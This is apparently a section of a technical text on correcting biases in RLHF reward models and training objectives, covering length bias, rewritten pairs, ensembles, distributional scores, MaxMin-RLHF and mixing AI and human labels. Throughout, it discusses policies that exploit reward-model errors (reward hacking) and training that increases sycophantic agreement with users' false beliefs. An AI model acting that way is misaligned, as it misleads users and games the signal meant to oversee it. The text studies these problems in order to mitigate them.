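When written criteria replace annotators, the values in a reward come from whoever writes the list and sets the weights, rather than from many people's choices, however badly training combines those. Suppose a user writes only that they are struggling with a loss, and a third of the weight goes to a criterion that the answer should not assume any religious belief. At α = 1, an answer that draws on faith loses a sixth of the maximum reward, even if the user would have found it the most comforting. This is a systematic bias rather than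 noise, because the criterion applies to every answer to that prompt throughout training.

In Weng and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the criteria that defined success for models from other developers. Those criteria presumably reflect the human feedback and company policies that shaped GPT-5. An annotator pool's preferences can thus reach a new system without anyone asking that system's users.

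Written criteria have an advantage over clicks because people can read them. An outsider who objects to the rule about religion can point to it and propose another, whereas nobody can find the corresponding rule in 100,000 comparisons. This helps only if the developer publishes the criteria, and even a published principle leaves much to interpretation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people who apply the same principles to the same answers often reach different verdicts, and an AI judge still has to choose a verdict in such cases.

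Jain and colleagues argue that people should keep a role even if AI judges become better than people at everything that has a correct answer. A person is right by definition about what they prefer, and an AI judge can only predict it. The argument is strongest for new situations, where there are no earlier choices to predict from. It is weaker where people's choices are unstable, or where they reward advice that leaves them worse off.

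## Correcting the reward and the training objective

Even when developers collect comparisons carefully, some labels will be biased and some annotators will disagree. Developers can also change what they compute from the labels, but most such corrections need information that the comparisons don't contain, such as which features are irrelevant to quality or which of a user's beliefs are false.

### Taking length out of the score

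The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every word in the answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, the reward model gave longer answers 1.25 extra points. Without those points, it ranks 750 pairs correctly instead of 765. But among the 120 pairs in which a short answer beat a long one, it now ranks 90 correctly instead of none. A correction can therefore lower accuracy on ordinary comparisons and still give a better training target, because adding words no longer raises the policy's reward.

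A charge per word removes only a straight-line relationship between length and reward. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, had the reward model produce two scores for each answer, Q for quality and L for length. They fitted the sum of the two to the comparisons and added terms that push length into L:

loss = comparison loss for (Q + L) + |correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length + overlap between the weights behind Q and L

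They then discarded L and trained the policy on Q alone. The table compares the result with that of an ordinary reward model. The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and about 22,000 human comparisons.

| | Ordinary reward model | Q alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of score with length | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy where the longer answer won | 86.8% | 82.4% |
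| Accuracy where the shorter answer won | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation with length almost disappeared, but the model still got most pairs wrong when people had preferred the shorter answer. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The accuracies imply that Q scored it higher in about 73%, down from 78% for the ordinary model. Some of this preference for length may be justified, since longer answers are often better and a model scores answers more consistently than people do. But the researchers measured correlation across answers to many prompts, so a score can be unrelated to length overall and still tend to be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

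In a small test, eight college students compared policies trained on Q with policies trained on an ordinary reward minus a length penalty. Both sets of policies wrote answers of similar average length, and the students preferred the policies trained on Q. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) similarly reports that removing length bias with a different method did not harm the reasoning or knowledge of 8-billion-parameter policies.

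These corrections do harm where people have good reason to want the longer answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds that two earlier length corrections often lost accuracy on pairs where the preferred answer was longer, while gaining it on the others. Its own method, which adjusts a reward model after training, improved accuracy where the better answer was shorter or had fewer exclamation marks, and maintained overall accuracy. Another approach, cited in *SteerRM* (2026), lets the weight on length vary with the context, so a request for a full explanation can be treated differently from a request for a date.

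Most methods also remove only biases that someone has already identified. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that relies less on length and formatting without being told to ignore them. However, its debiasing tests cover only those two features, so they don't show how the method would handle a bias nobody has identified.

### Rewritten training pairs

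Developers can also add comparisons in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. They labelled the preferred answer as better than the rewritten one, mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and trained their reward models further. The table shows how often the models disagreed with the human majority on the test pairs.

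| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 (from 40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Lists | +4.7 (from 12.6% to 17.3%) |
| Average | −6.9 (from 39.4% to 32.5%) |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, which the design of the pairs makes likely. If the feature adds b points to an answer's score, the loss on a new pair is

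−log σ(original gap − b)

The loss on the new pairs keeps falling as b becomes more negative, because the response with the feature is rejected in every one of them. Training can therefore teach the model to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it. Only the other comparisons limit how negative b becomes.

Whether overcorrection is bad depends on the feature. A model that penalizes lists overrides a real preference, but one that rewards flattery less than people do may be a better guide to good advice, even though it scores worse on this measure.

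*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses two kinds of rewritten pair. In the first, a language model improves or worsens a quality that matters, such as accuracy, and the better version is labeled as preferred. In the second, only the style changes, or the prompt makes the difference in quality irrelevant, and the reward model learns to score both versions equally. If a developer labels such a pair as a tie, the loss is smallest at b = 0, so training moves b toward 0. Someone still has to decide which qualities matter, and a rewrite meant to change only the style may change the content too.

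### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction for agreement with false beliefs. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses it:

λ = max{0, (1/η) × ln(m₁/m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of e^(ηr) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so it changes how often the policy agrees but not which agreeing answers or which corrections it favours.

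In the earlier example, the base policy agrees 40% of the time and agreeing answers score ln 1.5 higher than corrections. Then m₁/m₀ = 1.5^η, and the penalty is

λ = (1/η) × ln(1.5^η) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

With this penalty, agreement returns to 40% at any η, instead of reaching 84% at η = 5.

The penalty depends on η when scores vary within each group. Suppose again that all agreeing answers score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. At η = 1, training would raise agreement from 40% to 48%, and a penalty of 0.33 prevents the increase. At η = 2, the corrections that score 3 are enough to reduce agreement to 19%, so the penalty is zero and this improvement is kept.

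Even a perfect penalty only stops preference training from making the problem worse. If a model learned to agree 40% of the time from written demonstrations, it will still agree at the same rate after preference training. Shapira and colleagues also prove this result without testing it in training. They point to an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. They leave open how much of preference training's other benefits would remain.

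The developer must also know which beliefs are false. Suppose a user is right, the base policy agrees 90% of the time, and the reward is neutral. Applying the 0.41 penalty by mistake at η = 5 would cut agreement to 54%.

Detecting agreement is difficult too, because an answer can endorse a belief through what it emphasises or leaves out. An AI judge, a small classifier or a probe of the model's internal activations could detect it, but training will reinforce whatever agreement the detector misses. Suppose the detector misses a tenth of the agreeing answers in the main example, or 4% of all the base policy's answers. These keep their full reward, so agreement rises to 53% at η = 5 and 82% at η = 10, and most of it is the kind the detector misses.

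Shapira and colleagues also give a version with one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, since calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation. This version keeps average agreement at the base policy's level, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

### Averaging several reward models

A developer who does not know what a reward model gets wrong can train several on the same comparisons, each from different random starting settings, and use their average or lowest score. This ensemble helps with errors that the models do not share. Suppose each model's error has a shared part and an individual part, both with a standard deviation of one point. One model then has a total error of about 1.41 points. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.10, but adding more models cannot bring it below 1.

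A 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *ODIN*, found that ensembles of reward models reduce the exploitation of reward errors but do not eliminate it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) explains that the models in an ensemble often share systematic errors. Annotator bias is one such error. If five reward models all learned from the same labels to give longer answers 1.25 extra points, both their average and their lowest score would include those points. Disagreement between the models would alert a developer to unfamiliar answers, but not to the length bias, because all five models share it.

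### Why noise corrections keep a consistent tilt

Other methods assume that some labels are wrong at random. If annotators click on the wrong answer with probability ε, the developer can recover the share who prefer A from the share who clicked on it:

corrected share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

The table applies this formula with ε = 10% to labels with random errors and to the earlier example in which annotators favoured a longer answer.

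| Type of error | Share choosing A on quality | Observed share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of clicks wrong at random | 75% | 70% | 75% |
| Preference for the longer answer | 48% | 53% | 53.75% |

The correction fully fixes the random errors but makes the biased result slightly worse. The formula pushes every result away from an even split, so it never changes which answer has the majority, as it would have to do to correct the biased result.

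A robust method might instead give less weight to labels that the reward model considers unlikely. This helps if those labels are usually mistakes. In the example of 1,000 comparisons, though, the least likely labels are the 120 in which a short good answer beat a long poor one. Those labels are all correct, and they are the best evidence against rewarding length.

### When the choice model is wrong

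Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, address the case in which people do not choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. They first train a more flexible model to predict choices. It need not give each answer a single score, so it can represent preferences that go in a circle. They then fit the usual reward or policy with a modified loss:

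loss = loss on the real choices − loss on predicted choices for the same pairs + loss on predicted choices for new pairs

The same policy writes both the original answers and the new ones, so the last two terms are equal on average and cancel out over many samples. In any one dataset they differ, because the labelled pairs may be unusual by chance, and the difference partly corrects for this.

On Anthropic's public dataset, GPT-4o-mini preferred answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way over those from a DPO model 77% to 81% of the time. The gain on a summarising task was modest. Ye and colleagues think this is because they lacked a good copy of the policy that wrote the original summaries, which the cancellation requires. Both results rely on an AI judge, so they do not show that people would prefer the new answers as often.

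The method is "robust" only in a narrow sense. Ye and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall from the best policy has two main parts, one from the wrong choice model and one from the limited number of comparisons. Their method reduces the second part and leaves the first unchanged. In the earlier example of circular preferences with equally common pairs, it tends towards the same three equal scores as ordinary fitting and gets close to them with less data. The flexible model is also trained on the same labels, so it reproduces any bias in them.

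### Scores with a spread

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, responds to disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each answer. In one version, every answer has an average μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which plays the same role as σ in the Bradley–Terry model. Another version gives each answer a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. The spread stands for differences in what influenced the annotators, so it does not shrink to zero with more data.

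A measure called r² summarises a whole dataset:

r² = variation between answers' average scores / (that variation + average variation within an answer's scores)

The figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's dataset, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for the two together. A developer could take the drop as a warning that annotators had been answering different questions, even if nobody had recorded which question each one saw.

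The developer can also train cautiously by rewarding a low point in the range instead of the average. Suppose answer A has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and answer B has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A wins on average, but at the lowest 1% of the range A scores about −0.3 and B about 0.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this rule on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer:

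| Reward model trained on both kinds of label | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal spread, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal spread, lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that predicted a spread did worse than the ordinary model until the researchers used the low end of the range. The results show which answer an early reward model scored higher, not what a trained chatbot would say, and they predate current safeguards.

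Comparisons also provide less information about the spread than the formula implies. If A beats B 80% of the time, the gap divided by the combined spread must be 0.84. The gap could be 0.84 with a spread of 1, or 8.4 with a spread of 10. More comparisons help estimate the relative spreads, but only if the assumed shape is right. The method also treats the scores of A and B as independent draws, although one person judged both.

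Caution can also let a small minority of annotators come close to vetoing an answer. If 5% of annotators strongly object, the lowest 1% of the answer's scores comes entirely from them. That is useful when the answer gives instructions for a weapon, but harmful when it is an accurate account of evolution.

### The worst-off group and the individual user

MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, makes protection for smaller groups explicit. It sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each, and looks for the policy that does best for whichever group fares worst:

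maximise the smallest group average reward − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In the college-admissions chatbot example, higher-income students value grant information at 0.5 and other content at 0.6, while lower-income students value grant information at 1 and other content at 0. With no KL penalty, the best policy under this rule shows the grants 55% of the time, which gives both groups an average of 0.55. Always showing the grants would give the lower-income students 1 and the higher-income students 0.5. That policy is worse under the rule because the lowest group average would fall from 0.55 to 0.5, even though the lower-income students would gain 0.45.

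Even the 55% depends on where the developer sets the zero point for each group's scores. The rule needs a zero point to determine which group is worst off, but comparisons only provide the gaps between scores. If the developer sets each group's less favoured option to zero, the higher-income students value other content at 0.1 and grants at 0, and the lower-income students' values stay the same. The rule then shows the grants only 9% of the time, even though every student's preferences and their strength are unchanged.

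A personalised reward takes the user as an input, so it can score the same answer differently for different people instead of averaging their preferences. This suits preferences about tone, detail or religious content, where two users can both be right. It is riskier when users prefer answers that agree with them. In the earlier example, 20% of the population hold a misconception and choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, while everyone else chooses that answer 30% of the time. From a base rate of 40%, training at η = 1 on everyone's labels reduces agreement to 31%. Training only on the labels of those who hold the misconception raises it to 73% for them, because other users' labels no longer offset their bias.

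Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot had to use clues in the conversation to identify users who rewarded harmful encouragement. A personalised reward would provide that information directly. A developer could personalise the reward for style and keep a shared one for accuracy, but many requests are not purely about either. For example, someone who asks whether they were wrong to leave rubbish in a park wants a judgement, which no program can check.

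### A few human labels and many from an AI judge

Human labels are expensive and AI labels are cheap but biased, so a developer may want to use a small number of the former to correct a large number of the latter. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, do this while the model is training. Each batch of labels produces a gradient, which is the direction in which those labels push the model's parameters. Their method combines three:

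update = a × H + b × J_new + (1 − a − b) × J_same

H comes from n pairs that people labelled. J_same comes from an AI judge's labels on those same pairs, and J_new from the judge's labels on a much larger set. Comparing H with J_same reveals how the judge differs from people. If B is the average difference between the judge's gradient and the human one, then

bias of the update = (1 − a) × B

Earlier methods set a = 1, which removes this bias. But the small number of human labels then limits their precision, however many AI labels the developer adds. Frankel and colleagues accept some bias in return for a steadier update. With unlimited AI labels, the best choice is

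a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where S is the part of the variation in the human gradient that the judge's labels do not predict. With B² = 0.01 and S = 1, the formula gives:

| Human labels per update (n) | Best a | Expected squared error | Error with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.0067 | 0.0200 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 |

The update relies on the judge when there are few human labels, and increasingly on people as the number of human labels grows. The developer doesn't know B or S in advance, so the method adjusts a and b during training, partly by comparing two halves of the human-labelled batch.

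Frankel and colleagues trained the scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on a public dataset. They kept the original labels for 5% of the comparisons as the human labels and used weaker reward models to label the rest. Most of the weaker models' errors concerned style, such as wordiness and formatting. The table shows accuracy on new comparisons.

| Judge's agreement with the original labels | Original labels only | Both kinds pooled | Best earlier method (a = 1) | *ABC-Align* |
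|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Simple pooling fails when the judge is poor, and *ABC-Align* comes first in every row. But its accuracy is higher with the judge that agrees 74% of the time than with the better judge. It also gains five points from a judge with random parameters, whose output contains no information about preferences. That gain probably comes from steadier updates, as the theory allows, which suggests that some of the advantage in the other rows does too.

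The researchers also fine-tuned a whole 3-billion-parameter model with DPO. Instead of using the judge, they flipped 10% of the labels at random. Accuracy reached 72% with 5% of the trusted labels, compared with 68% for training on 30% of the trusted labels alone. The trusted labels came from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled, so this test does not involve human preferences.

The method assumes that the trusted labels are correct. Suppose people would choose an answer 50% of the time based on its content alone, but they choose it 60% of the time because it has bold type, and an AI judge chooses it 90% of the time. The correction aims for 60%, so it leaves people's bias toward bold type in place. The method also assumes that the pairs people label resemble those the judge labels. A developer who sends people only the hardest pairs, which is often a sensible use of their time, breaks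 that assumption and may wrongly estimate how the judge behaves on the rest.

### Failures and remedies

| Failure | Correction | Evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for length or style | Separate scores or rewritten pairs | Tests on reward models, few on people | Biases nobody has named, and cases where the feature is useful |
| Training increases agreement with false beliefs | Agreement penalty | A proof, and a related best-of-N experiment | The base policy's own agreement, and any that the detector misses |
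| Errors that differ between reward models | Ensemble | Partial success in cited work | Errors that the models share |
| Random wrong clicks | Noise-robust loss | Exact if the error rate is known | Consistent tilts |
| Wrong model of choice | Ye and colleagues' modified loss | A proof, and wins according to an AI judge | The error in the choice model |
| Annotators use different standards | Distributional scores with caution | Tests on early reward models | Whether an objection is justified |
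| Averaging overrides a group | MaxMin-RLHF or personalised rewards | Worked examples here, not trials | The choice of zero point, or each user's taste for agreement |
| AI labels differ from human ones | *ABC-Align* | Tests on models of 3 billion parameters | Bias in the human labels |
| Annotators cannot see an error or a later outcome | None of the above | Hindsight feedback helped in simulated shopping | Outcomes that nobody can check or simulate |
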